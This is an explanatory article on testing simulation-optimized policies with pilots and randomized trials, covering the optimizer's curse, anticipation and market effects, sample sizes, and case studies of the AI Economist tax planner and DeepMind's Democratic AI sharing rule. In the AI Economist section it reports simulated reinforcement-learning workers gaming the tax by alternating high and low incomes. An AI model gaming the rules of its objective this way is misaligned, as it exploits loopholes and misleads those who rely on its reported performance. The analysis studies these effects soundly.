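# Field Pilots and Randomized Trials as Checks on Policies Optimized in Simulation

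## What a small trial can and cannot test

Economists and computer scientists can use a computer to design a tax, a benefit or a rule for sharing money. They build a simulator, which is a computer model of a population and its economy, to predict what each candidate rule would do. The simulator includes an agent model, which specifies how each simulated person responds, such as how many hours a parent works when a benefit shrinks with earnings, or whether a family keeps a child in school. A program then scores many candidate rules and keeps the best one, which is called a simulation-optimized policy. Its score is a prediction about people who have never lived under that policy.

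A pilot is a small or temporary run of a policy with real people. It is a randomized trial if the policy is assigned at random, so that the groups differ on average only in whether they receive it. Some simulation-optimized policies have reached this stage. One is the AI Economist, a tax schedule that crowdworkers later played as a game. School grants, basic income and earnings supplements have a longer record of trials, though officials and researchers, rather than optimizers, designed most of those policies. All of these tests share the difficulty that a limited number of people receive, for a limited time, a policy meant to be permanent and nationwide.

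### Why the best-scoring rule tends to be overrated

To optimize a tax schedule with one rate for each income band, for example, a program runs the simulated population under a starting set of rates and computes a score, such as average income with a bonus for equality. It then changes the rates slightly, runs the population again and keeps changes that raise the score. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn by trial and error, does this on a very large scale. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that researchers who own the simulator can easily generate millions of simulated histories, so computing time limits them more than data does. Rawat also lists reliance on accurate simulators as one of the constraints on what these methods have achieved.

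Each candidate's score is its true value plus an error. Even if the errors average zero over all candidates, the winner's error is positive on average, because a positive error makes a candidate more likely to win. Smith and Winkler (2006) worked this out in *The Optimizer's Curse* for a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value. If three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate is right on average with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten options, it averages 1.54.

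*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a two-line general proof. Here W is the option with the highest estimate, and T is the truly best option.

- estimate(W) − true(W) ≥ estimate(W) − true(T), because T is truly worth at least as much as W.
- estimate(W) − true(T) ≥ estimate(T) − true(T), because W has the highest estimate.

The last quantity averages zero if the estimates are unbiased, so the overestimate of the winner averages zero or more. Smith and Winkler add that the problem shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest, and when the errors are positively correlated. The second condition matters for simulators. If a simulator overstates economic growth by the same amount under every tax schedule, the ranking does not change. The ranking can change when errors differ between rules, as errors in the agent model usually do. For example, a wrong guess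 about how people respond to very high tax rates makes only the schedules with those rates look better than they are.

The errors discussed so far are random noise, which more data would reduce. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show that the problem survives unlimited data when the model has the wrong shape. In their example, a policy has one setting, t, between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises linearly to a peak at t₀, then falls linearly to zero at t = 1. An analyst with infinitely many observations at randomly chosen values of t fits a single straight line through the origin. The slope of that line is (1 + t₀)/2 times the peak outcome.

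If the peak is at t₀ = 0.99, the fitted line is almost perfect, with a mean squared error of about 0.3% of the squared peak. But the line always rises, so the optimizer sets the dial to 1, where the model predicts 99.5% of the peak outcome and the true outcome is zero. A good average fit is therefore weak evidence that the model is accurate at the one point the optimizer picks.

The paper concedes that the cliff in this example is artificial, and it adds a more realistic test. This test simulates the matching of refugees to cities, calibrated to a real programme, but no assignment can raise expected employment above what random assignment achieves. The usual method, which uses a predictive model both to pick the assignment and to estimate the gain, still produced estimated improvements of around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% reported in published studies of refugee matching. A large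 simulated gain is therefore compatible with no real gain, though this does not prove the published gains false. After seeing the critique, one of the original teams went on to establish gains by a method that does not rely on a predictive model. Evaluating decisions with a model is common. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that fitted a model, optimized a decision and reported the improvement, 53 relied on a model to evaluate the result, and 35 of those used the same model that had picked the decision.

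A separate objection applies even to an agent model with no errors about the present. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that people take expected policies into account when they choose how to act, so the equations that describe their behaviour under one policy change when the policy does. A simulation that holds those equations fixed therefore cannot compare alternative policy rules, however well it has forecast in the past.

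Economists responded with structural models, whose estimated parameters describe preferences and constraints. They hope that people's taste for leisure stays the same when a tax rate changes, even though their hours of work change. A trial is one way to test this assumption.

### What the trial measures

Let Y(d, s, h) be a person's outcome, such as yearly earnings. Here d is the person's own treatment (1 with the policy, 0 without), s is the share treated, meaning the fraction of the market or community that receives the policy, and h is how long people expect the policy to last. A small trial estimates

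E[Y(1, near 0, short) − Y(0, near 0, short)],

where E stands for the average over people. The policy question is

E[Y(1, 1, permanent) − Y(0, 0, permanent)].

Only d changes in the trial expression, so the trial measures the direct response, which is what people do when they receive the policy while prices, wages and everyone else's treatment stay as they were. Random assignment makes this estimate very credible and useful for checking an agent model. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Todd and Wolpin (2023) describe a check in which the researcher fits the model to the control group alone, forecasts what the treated group will do, and compares the forecast with what that group did. They trace the method to a 1985 study by Wise, who fitted a model of housing demand to families without a rent subsidy and then forecast the behaviour of families who had been offered one in an experiment. If the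 forecast is wrong, the model is at fault, because random assignment made the two groups alike in everything else.

The policy question changes s and h as well, and it may change what "1" stands for. A trial's own staff may deliver the policy with more care than ordinary offices would. Write 1 for the trial's version and 1′ for the version that ordinary offices would deliver, so that the policy question strictly concerns Y(1′, 1, permanent). The policy's true effect minus the trial's estimate is then the sum of three gaps:

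- **Duration gap:** E[Y(1, 0, permanent) − Y(0, 0, permanent)] − E[Y(1, 0, short) − Y(0, 0, short)]
- **Scale gap:** E[Y(1, 1, permanent) − Y(1, 0, permanent)]
- **Delivery gap:** E[Y(1′, 1, permanent) − Y(1, 1, permanent)]

Adding the three gaps to the trial's estimate cancels every intermediate term. The order of the steps does not affect the total, but it can affect the size of each gap, for instance if good delivery matters more in a crowded programme. Economists often use the term "scale effect", which is broader than the scale gap and covers any difference between a policy's effect in a small trial and in full use, including differences due to who delivers it.

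The duration gap comes from anticipation effects, which are changes in behaviour caused by people's expectations about the policy's future, including when it will end. The gap can be positive or negative. Lucas analysed a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Firms that know the credit will soon vanish bring their purchases forward, while firms that expect it to stay have no reason to hurry, so a short pilot would make the credit look far more effective than it would be if permanent. With a cost of capital of 14% a year and depreciation of 15%, introducing a credit that firms believe is fleeting and frequently repeated raises their desired stock of equipment by about seven times as much as introducing one they believe is permanent. Under a milder assumption, with the credit off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio is about 4.5.

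A short pilot of cash payments to households would instead understate the effect of a permanent program on spending. In the theory of consumption that Lucas uses, people spend in proportion to their permanent income, a discounted average of what they expect to receive from now on. If they discount each future year by 5%, a supplement that they know will last three years raises permanent income by about 14% (1 − 0.95³) as much as a permanent one would, so a three-year pilot would show about a seventh of the permanent effect on spending. Households that cannot borrow or save as the theory assumes would spend more of the money at once, so the true ratio could be much higher.

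The scale gap comes mostly from general-equilibrium effects, which are changes in prices, wages, jobs or taxes that occur because many people receive the policy and that also affect people who do not. Financing is one source of these effects. A foundation or research budget can pay for a trial, but a national scheme needs taxes, and taxpayers may change their behaviour too.

*Decomposition of Spillover Effects Under Misspecification (2026)* shows how a policy affects prices in a simple linear market where it raises the demand of eligible households. The market-clearing price moves in proportion to the share treated. If one eligible household in a thousand receives the policy, the price moves by a thousandth of what it would at full coverage, which is too little for any trial to detect. The paper splits the marginal effect of treating more households into a direct effect, a local effect on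 others nearby and a global effect through prices.

The price effect in a small trial is not negligible per recipient. In a market of a million people, one more recipient moves the price only slightly, but the change reaches everyone, and the sum can rival the recipient's own gain. The trial misses this effect because the treated and control groups face the same price, so comparing them cancels it out. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium (2021)* shows that in a large market the measured direct effect approaches the difference between treated and untreated people at fixed prices. The indirect effect depends on how much the policy shifts excess demand, how strongly excess demand reacts to prices, and how much prices affect people's outcomes. The paper proposes adding small random price changes to an ordinary trial to measure the missing price responses. This helps when researchers can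 change the prices, but those running a benefit trial can't easily change the local wage, so other researchers have instead varied the share of people treated across whole markets.

The delivery gap has no such formula. Besides staffing, it includes the effects of being in a study. In *The Devil's in the Caveats*, a book on basic income experiments, Widerquist lists several difficulties of testing. One is the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they know someone is watching. He also lists community effects and long-term effects, which correspond closely to the scale and duration gaps. He concludes that a basic income has many effects that no small controlled experiment can observe.

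Trials could in principle vary s, h and the manner of delivery, but they usually do not. Todd and Wolpin note that cost makes it infeasible to vary a programme's design or length of exposure extensively, and that most trials test a single treatment.

### Two rules and one trial

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A simulator scores two rules and splits each predicted gain into the part from direct responses and the part that comes through markets.

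| Rule | Direct gain | Gain through markets | Simulated total | Total if market effects are zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 12 | 3 |

The optimizer picks B. The government is cautious and runs a small trial of B first.

Suppose the simulator's estimates of the direct gains are right, but the market effects do not exist. The trial finds a gain of 3, exactly as the simulator predicted for direct responses. This reassures everyone, and the government adopts B. B delivers 3 where A would have delivered 8, a loss of 5 even though the trial went perfectly.

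Someone who distrusts the simulator altogether could run trials of both rules and adopt the one with the larger measured effect. This would be A, with an effect of 8 against 3 for B. If the market effects are real, A delivers 10 where B would have delivered 12, a loss of 2.

Each trial gave the same correct answer in both worlds, so a larger sample would not have helped. The choice between A and B depends on λ, the fraction of the predicted market gains that is real. If λ is the same for both rules, A is worth 8 + 2λ and B is worth 3 + 9λ, so B is better only if λ exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. A government that has no idea about λ has some reason to prefer A, since choosing A could leave it at most 2 worse off than the other rule would, compared with 5 for choosing B (as long as λ lies between zero and one). But that reason rests on caution, and the trials support it only by confirming the 8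 and the 3.

### Correcting the model and optimizing again

If people respond less in the trial than in the agent model, researchers can put the measured responses into the simulator and run the search again. This improves the simulator, but the policy that the new search selects may still be unsafe.

If trials found every direct gain from rules A and B to be half of what the simulator predicted, A's direct gain would drop from 8 to 4 and B's from 3 to 1.5. With the market predictions unchanged, A would score 6 and B would score 10.5. The correction lowers A's score more because A has the larger direct gain, which is the part a trial can measure. B's lead would grow from 2 to 4.5, and the share of B's score that comes through untested channels would grow from 75% to 86%.

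In a well-built simulator, halving the direct responses would also shrink the market effects, because market effects are the sum of many direct responses. If the market gains also halve, A scores 5 and B scores 6, so B still wins, though three-quarters of its score remains untested. How far a price moves also depends on things that no small trial of A or B measures, such as how readily employers hire when wages fall.

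Because of the optimizer's curse, removing errors in the direct responses can increase the part of the winner's overstatement that comes from market errors, since the search then selects on market errors alone. Suppose that ten rules are equal in value, and that each score contains two independent errors, one in the direct response and one in the market effect, each with a standard deviation of one. The combined error has a standard deviation of √2, so by Smith and Winkler's figure for ten options, the winner's score is too high by 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18 on average. Half of that, 1.09, comes from the market error. If perfect trials remove every error in the direct responses and the search is run again, the winner's score is too high by 1.54 on average. The total overstatement has fallen, which is a gain, but the part that comes from the market error has risen from 1.09 to 1.54.

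Statistical remedies for the winner's curse do not solve this problem. The standard remedy needs no predictive model. It evaluates a new rule on data from a past randomized trial, counting only the people whose random assignment matched what the new rule would have given them and weighting them to represent the rest. But Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), who build on this method in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, state that it requires that one person's outcome not depend on what others receive. In the notation above, s must not matter. They also find that the rule with the best expected chance of passing a significance test stays close to the policy that generated the data. Staying close is sensible when re-optimizing after a pilot, because a small change to a tested rule leaves less room for untested errors, but it also removes much of the reason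 for having a simulator.

### How many people a trial needs

Even the direct response can be hard to measure. Let d now be the size of the effect in standard deviations of the outcome. With n people in each arm of a trial, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/n) in the same units. For a trial to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to clear the threshold, plus 0.84 for the 80%). Solving d = 2.8 × √(2/n) for n gives 15.7/d² people per arm, which statisticians round to 16/d².

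For an effect of d = 0.1, the rule gives 1,600 people per arm, or 3,200 in all. Halving the effect to d = 0.05 quadruples the required sample to 6,400 per arm, or 12,800 in all.

This problem is worst for rules like B. Suppose the outcome in the illustration has a standard deviation of 60. A's direct gain of 8 is then 0.13 standard deviations, which a trial with 900 people per arm can detect. B's direct gain of 3 is 0.05 standard deviations, and detecting it takes 6,400 people per arm. With only 900 per arm, B would have less than one chance in five of showing a significant effect, and a government could easily conclude that the rule had failed when the trial was too small.

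Comparing the optimizer's best policy with its second-best is harder still, because the top candidates in a long search often differ very little. A trial that varies the share of people treated randomizes whole towns or labour markets. People in the same town face the same prices and local shocks, so the trial's precision depends far more on the number of towns than on the number of residents, and few trials can include many towns.

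## The AI Economist's tax schedule played by crowdworkers

In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues trained a program to set income tax rates in a simulated economy, then paid crowdworkers to play a version of the same game under one of the resulting schedules. In the simulation, the program's taxes scored 16% higher than the best rival schedule. When people played, the AI schedule scored about the same as that rival on the measure the program had optimized, and higher on a different measure.

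### Four workers and a planner

The simulator is a game on a grid with four workers. They walk around gathering wood and stone, and a worker can turn one unit of each into a house, which pays coins. Depending on their skill, workers earn 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 or 22.2 coins per house. They cannot walk through water or through each other's houses. They can also post offers to buy or sell wood and stone. Every action costs some labour, and each worker tries to maximize

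utility = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L,

where C is the worker's coins after tax, L is the labour spent so far, and η is a positive number that sets how quickly extra coins lose their value.

The workers are neural networks that start with no knowledge of the game and learn to play it well through reinforcement learning. With practice they specialize in roles that nobody programmed. Low-skilled workers gather materials and sell them, while the most skilled worker buys materials and builds. A later system, the LLM Economist, uses language models as the workers.

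A game lasts 1,000 steps, split into ten tax periods. At the start of each period another neural network, the planner, sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the period, the four workers pay their tax and share the revenue equally. The planner has data on everyone's position, coins and materials, but none on skill or labour. Its objective is to maximize equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 − Gini × N/(N − 1), where Gini is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, and N is the number of workers. Equality is 1 if all workers have the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything.

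Training the workers and the planner together is unstable because changes in taxes alter which actions are best for the workers, whose response then alters which taxes are best for the planner. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then introduced taxes and gradually raised the cap on rates from 10% to 100%.

### Where the simulated gain came from

The planner had three rivals: no tax at all, the US federal rates of 2018 (10% to 37%), and a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. Saez's formula gives the best marginal rate at income z as

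τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + α(z) × e(z)).

G(z) is the weight society puts on an extra coin for people who earn more than z. α(z) compares the number of people earning about z with the number earning more. e(z) is the elasticity, the percentage by which income rises when the share of an extra coin that people keep rises by 1%. When elasticity is high, taxes discourage a lot of work, so the formula sets a lower rate.

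Zheng and colleagues trained workers under each system and obtained these averages:

| Tax system | Coins produced | Equality | Equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI planner | 2,907 | 57% | 1,664 |
| Saez formula | 2,759 | 52% | 1,435 |
| No tax | 3,285 | 39% | 1,278 |
| US federal | 2,656 | 48% | 1,261 |

Ten training runs with different random seeds make luck an unlikely explanation for the planner's lead. But all ten used the same kind of simulated worker, so they share any mistake in the agent model.

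Zheng and colleagues give two reasons why the planner produced more equality than the Saez schedule. First, the Saez rates in this economy mostly fall as income rises, so they take less from the richest worker to redistribute. Second, under the Saez rates, the low-skilled workers gathered less and the most skilled worker spent more time gathering instead of buying from them, so the low-skilled workers earned less from trade. The most skilled worker also built less, which helps explain why the Saez economy produced fewer coins.

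In a later version of the work, *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) found that this market effect lowered the earnings of the two least skilled workers when the planner raised the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, although neither of them ever earned that much. The most skilled worker responded to the higher rate by buying fewer materials, so prices and sales fell. The optimizer had searched for tax rates that exploit this general-equilibrium effect.

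The simulated workers also learned to game the tax by alternating between high and low incomes. As a made-up example, suppose a schedule takes 50% of the first 100 coins earned in each period and 20% of anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 100 in tax, but one who earns 200 in the first and nothing in the second pays 70. The workers did this under both the Saez rates and the planner's, but in the 2022 version they did not do it under the US federal rates, which rise with income. Gaming cost the planner some revenue, but its taxes still raised the most.

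### What changed before people played

The human players were US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Zheng and colleagues first built a pool of about 300 people who had practised the game without any information about taxes. Groups of four then played four five-minute games, one under each tax system, in random order. Each player received $5 plus a bonus of six cents per unit of utility, up to $10. On average, players earned $11.26 for about half an hour.

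People cannot play as fast as neural networks, so the researchers changed the rules:

| | Simulation | Human test |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Wood and stone for coins | None |
| Actions that cost labour | Moving, gathering, trading, building | Building only |
| Labour per house | 10 units | 15 units |
| Length of a game | 1,000 steps | 3,000 steps, over five minutes |
| Start of the top tax bracket | 510 coins | 170 coins (every threshold divided by three) |
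| AI tax rates | Planner resets them every period | One fixed schedule, the "Camelback" |
| Saez rates | Formula recalculates them every period | Fixed at their average |

The researchers divided the bracket thresholds by three because the human players earned less than the simulated workers, and the upper brackets would otherwise have been empty. The screen showed players how many more houses they could profitably build in the current tax period.

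The Camelback, a fixed schedule named for its shape, has higher rates than its rivals on incomes between 39 and 160 coins (before the division by three). Zheng and colleagues picked it from a set of AI policies that had done at least as well as the rivals in simulation, and they describe its simulated performance as competitive with Saez. The 16% lead came from a planner that adjusted its rates every period, and no human played under that planner. A tie between the Camelback and Saez among people is therefore roughly what the simulator predicted, and it neither confirms nor refutes the 16% lead.

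The AI Economist paper also mentions that planners whose choices were more random transferred less well to new conditions. If the researchers learned this from human play, they chose the Camelback schedule partly for its results with people, and the optimizer's curse would apply to the human scores as well.

Zheng and colleagues removed trading from the game because they tried several interfaces and found none that people could use well enough. They argue that players still faced the same basic incentives, since they wanted coins, disliked labour and valued each extra coin a little less. That is true of the direct response to a tax, but low-skilled players could no longer earn anything by selling wood to skilled ones, and this trade had produced part of the AI planner's advantage.

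This was a lost opportunity, because a small game can measure effects that a field trial usually misses. Everyone in the game pays the tax, the players' own taxes fund the payments they receive, and the policy lasts as long as the game does. With a working market, the human game could have tested the simulator's predictions about prices, at least for an economy of four people.

### How people played

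People blocked each other, some by building houses to seal off areas that had wood and stone, and others by trapping players in corners. The simulated workers could have blocked others too, but they had learned not to. Partly because of the blocking, total production varied widely from game to game when people played.

There are two possible explanations for the blocking, with different implications for the simulator. The agent model may be wrong about people, who may enjoy beating a rival or overrate the value of hoarding. Or the new rules may have made blocking more attractive. In the simulation, a worker who sealed off the wood would lose time for profitable trade, but without a market there was no trade to give up. Zheng and colleagues suggest that both played a part.

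Zheng and colleagues compared human play with simulations under the original rules, so a mismatch could come from the players or the rules. One way to tell which would be to retrain the simulated workers under the rules used with human players and see whether they start blocking as well. This is close to the check that Todd and Wolpin describe.

The researchers also dropped every game in which the four players together produced fewer than 1,000 coins, because of lost connections, idle players and similar problems. This removed 6 of 57 games in the first batch and 8 of 68 in the second. The rule is understandable but risky, because production is half of the score. If one tax system discouraged work or provoked more blocking, its worst games would be the most likely to be dropped.

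### Two batches and two measures

The first batch had 58 players and 51 usable games, and the researchers formed new groups after each game from whoever was available. Average equality times productivity ranged from 855 to 1,179 across the four tax systems, compared with 1,261 to 1,664 in the simulation. The AI schedule scored higher than no tax and the US federal rates, and about the same as the Saez schedule, but only its difference from no tax was statistically significant.

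The test overstated the evidence for even that result because it treated players as separate observations. It compared each player's average score under one tax system with the same player's average under another. But the score, equality times productivity, is calculated for the whole game, so all four players in a game get the same number.

The tie with Saez is also weak evidence that the two schedules are equally good. Each tax system had only about 13 usable games, and production varied a lot, so the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of 16% in either direction.

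In the second batch, each of the 17 groups stayed together for all four games. Zheng and colleagues compared whole groups, which is the sounder method. For this batch they report a different measure, an average of the players' utilities weighted by the inverse of each player's final coins. The AI schedule averaged 42, and the other three averaged 24, 36 and 37. All three differences from the AI schedule were statistically significant.

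This is the best result for the AI schedule, which outperformed the Saez formula even though the new measure was closer to the formula's objective than to the planner's. The planner had trained on equality times productivity, while the researchers had set up the Saez formula to favour people with low incomes in a similar way to the new measure.

However, each comparison uses only 9 to 17 groups after the exclusions. By the sample-size rule, even 17 groups are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, and significant results from samples this small tend to exaggerate the true difference. At six cents a unit, the lead over the runner-up was worth about 30 cents per game. The results section also reports each measure for only one batch, so it is unclear whether the AI schedule would have won on the weighted measure in the first batch or tied with Saez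 on the original measure in the second.

The Saez schedule may also have performed below its best. Its rates were based on the incomes and responses of simulated workers who could trade. In the 2022 version, Zheng and colleagues found that the usual statistical method put the elasticity in their simulator at about 0.87, but the Saez formula scored highest with a value of about 3. If G is 0.4 and α is 1.5, the formula gives a tax rate of 31% with the lower elasticity and 12% with the higher one. With the better value, the planner's simulated lead over Saez was 12%, down from 16%, though other parts of the set-up had also changed, so the drop can't be attributed to the elasticity alone. In 2020, the team had estimated the elasticity with a method similar to the usual one, and the Mechanical Turk participants played under the resulting rates.

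### The case for transfer

Zheng and colleagues call the human results encouraging. The program worked without economic theory or an estimate of how people respond to taxes. The team changed only the bracket thresholds and did not retrain the program on human data. The rules and the players' behaviour both differed from the simulation, yet the AI schedule at least matched every rival on both measures. Salesforce's announcement, *The AI Economist*, counts all 125 games, including the 14 that the analysis excluded, and calls the transfer to human play "surprising and encouraging". The company sees promise in the method for finding good tax policies for real economies.

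The evidence supports the narrower claim that a schedule designed in a simulator did not fail when people played under it, though it could have. This tells us little about whether the schedule is the best one for people, and other results from the same team suggest that it probably is not. In the 2022 version, they trained planners on several maps with different barriers and starting positions for the workers. Planners trained on the same map for the same goal settled on similar tax rates, but changing the map or goal typically made the difference between schedules almost four times as large. Zheng and colleagues present this as a sign that the method adapts well. It also means that the best rates depend on details as small as which workers can reach the wood, and removing the market is a much bigger change.

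In 2020, the researchers wrote that they did not endorse their schedule for the real economy, and they listed what the simulator leaves out, including people's concern for others and any realistic account of skill.

The version published in *Science Advances* in 2022 has no human test in its main article. All the results come from simulated workers, now in groups of four and ten. With ten workers, the planner's lead over Saez shrinks from 12% to 8.6% on equality times productivity, and from 8% to 2% on a welfare measure that favours low earners.

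The article also claims that the method escapes the Lucas critique because the simulated workers relearn their behaviour whenever taxes change. This addresses one part of Lucas's objection, but the workers relearn to maximise a utility function that the researchers wrote, which includes only coins and labour. That function may omit what motivates a human player to trap a stranger in a corner.

Salesforce's summary of the journal version calls the method "trustworthy and more effective than traditional economic methods". In the article itself, the researchers write that their results are "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy".

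## DeepMind's sharing rules tested on new groups of players

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, designed a rule for sharing the proceeds of a joint investment. They trained simulated players to imitate recorded human play, whereas the AI Economist's planner learned from simulated workers whose behaviour was not based on human data. They optimized the rule to maximize the number of players who would vote for it. After testing the rule on people, they added the new records and trained again.

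### The investment game

Four strangers play online for ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive a fixed amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. Everyone privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the four.

If the rule is an equal split, a coin in the fund becomes 1.6 coins and sends 0.4 back to each player. The contributor loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 between them, so everyone is tempted to hold back. Koster and colleagues compared three ordinary rules:

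- **Strict egalitarian:** everyone gets the same amount.
- **Libertarian:** everyone gets back 1.6 times what they put in.
- **Liberal egalitarian:** everyone gets a share in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that they put in.

Suppose the richest player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the others put in all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 to 27.2 coins, and the three rules divide it like this:

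| Rule | Richest player | Each poorer player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richest player ends the round with 8.9 coins after contributing, but would have 10 after contributing nothing. In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over the ten rounds under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute, but the richest players did not, and they gave less when the others were poorer. A good rule therefore has to reward the poorer players without discouraging the richest player from contributing.

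### The loop, step by step

1. **Record.** The researchers collected pilot games from about 4,000 people, under many different rules and endowments.
2. **Imitate.** They trained virtual players, neural networks that take in everyone's coins, contributions and payouts and predict how many coins one person will contribute next. They chose among versions by testing them on 384 new people. A separate formula predicts votes. The pilots had shown that people vote mainly on their payout relative to their endowment, so if a and b are a player's total payouts under rules A and B, each divided by the player's coins per round, the probability of a vote for A is 1/(1 + e^(−1.4(a − b))).
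3. **Optimize.** Another network, the rule itself, takes in the current round's endowments and contributions and outputs four shares. Reinforcement learning adjusted it 10,000 times to win more votes from the virtual players. Its opponent in every simulated election was the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a tournament among many blends of the ordinary rules.
4. **Test.** New people played ten practice rounds with an equal split, then ten rounds under each of two rules, and voted. They then played four more paid rounds. The chance of getting each rule was its share of the group's votes, so nobody gained by voting insincerely.
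5. **Repeat.** The new games joined the training data for the next set of virtual players, and so for the next rule.

The final rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, except that players who put in less than about half of their coins get almost nothing back. It does not depend on earlier rounds, a restriction the researchers imposed partly to keep the rule easy to describe.

### How people voted

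The AI rule won 513 of 776 votes against the strict egalitarian rule (66%), 450 of 740 against the libertarian rule (61%) and 951 of 1,744 against the liberal egalitarian rule (54.5%). The total of 1,744 is probably an error. The counts for each endowment add up to 1,768, and only that figure is consistent with the number of participants in the whole study, so the share was more likely 53.8%. Koster and colleagues tested significance by shuffling the votes of whole groups, which avoids treating the four players in a game as independent observations.

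The supplement to the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), also gives the virtual players' predictions. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, the AI rule's vote share was:

| Coins per round | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% |

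The journal article pools the two most unequal conditions, where the AI rule won 47.4% of votes, and reports no reliable preference either way. However, its test was one-tailed, so it could detect only a preference for the AI rule. In the most unequal condition alone, 210 of 372 people voted against the AI rule. If those votes were independent, a gap that large in either direction would arise by chance about once in 70 tries. The evidence is weaker than that because votes within a group are correlated and this was one of five conditions, but it suggests a loss for the AI rule rather than a tie.

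Averaged over the five endowments, the simulator predicted shares of 64%, 55% and 51% against the three rivals. These were in the right order but all somewhat too low, whereas the optimizer's curse would have made them too high. The simulator also predicted nearly the same narrow win over the liberal egalitarian rule at every level of inequality, while the human result ranged from a clear win to a probable loss. The slope in the voting formula may pull the predictions towards 50%, so the wrong winner in the top row matters more than the size of the errors. A government relying on the simulator to choose a rule for a very unequal society would have picked the less popular one.

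Koster and colleagues also compared the AI rule with human referees. They trained 61 former players for up to an hour, paid them £2 for every vote they won, and let them divide the fund in groups with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4. About 62% of the players preferred the AI rule. The human referees were more reluctant to give the richest player a small payout, and they rewarded poorer players less for contributing most of what they had. However, they had practised on only three full games with virtual players, while the optimizer had trained on millions.

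### The same optimizer with the wrong players

A rule may do badly with people because the agent model was bad, the goal was badly chosen or the search stopped too early. To isolate the effect of the agent model, Koster and colleagues trained a second rule in the same way but replaced the virtual players with payoff-maximizing ones. In each round, these players shifted their contribution in the direction that would raise their own return in that round, assuming nobody else changed theirs. They still voted by the formula derived from human votes, so the two simulators differed only in how they modeled people's contributions.

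When players started with unequal endowments, the second rule paid mainly the poorer ones. When people played under it, the richest player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less, including the poorer players. Of 736 people who tried both rules, 421 (57.2%) preferred the one trained on human data.

The poorer players lost because the fund depended heavily on the richest player, who holds 10 of the group's 16 coins when endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2. If everyone contributes everything, the fund grows to 25.6 coins, and an equal share is 6.4. If the richest player contributes nothing, the fund is at most 9.6 coins, and each poorer player gets 3.2 even when all of it goes to them.

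The voting formula helps explain how the optimizer ended up there. An extra coin raises the payout ratio of a player with 2 coins by 0.5 and that of a player with 10 coins by only 0.1, and the poorer players have three of the four votes. The optimizer can therefore always gain votes by moving money away from the richest player, unless the predicted drop in contributions outweighs the gain. The human-trained agent model predicted a large enough drop to limit this redistribution, but the payoff-maximizing model did not, so the optimizer kept moving money away from the richest player.

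The trial could expose this because it put whole groups under each rule. The poorer players were harmed by someone else's response to the rule, which is a small example of a scale effect. A trial that compared treated and untreated people within the same group would have tended to hide this harm.

Self-interest may still be a useful assumption. The simulated players in this comparison were short-sighted as well as selfish, and a model of selfish players who look several rounds ahead might have produced a better rule. With equal endowments, the two rules did about equally well, and the human-trained one received 71 of 148 votes. Its share was just under 60% across the four unequal conditions combined. The rule trained on the simpler player model therefore lost only when endowments were unequal, which is when redistribution matters.

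### A common pool that can run dry

The investment game starts afresh each round, so free riding in one round does not reduce players' endowments in the next. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which players' choices affect later rounds. A pool starts at its maximum of 200 coins. In each round, a rule sets how much of the pool each of four players receives, and the players decide how much to keep and how much to return. Returned coins grow by 40%, but if the pool reaches zero, it never recovers.

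The group can sustain the pool by returning 1/1.4, or about 71%, of what it receives. Starting from a full pool, the four players can then keep a total of about 57 coins per round indefinitely. But the pool can also collapse from 200 coins to 58.8 in a single round if the rule offers each player 50 coins, two players return nothing, and the others return 14 and 28.

The researchers wrote three baseline rules with one formula. If R is the pool and cᵢ is what player i returned in the last round, then player i is offered

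w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ/(total returned).

With w = 1, everyone gets the same offer, and free riders do well until the pool is empty. With w = 0, offers are proportional to past returns, so a player who returns nothing once gets nothing from then on. The third baseline sets w at 0.5.

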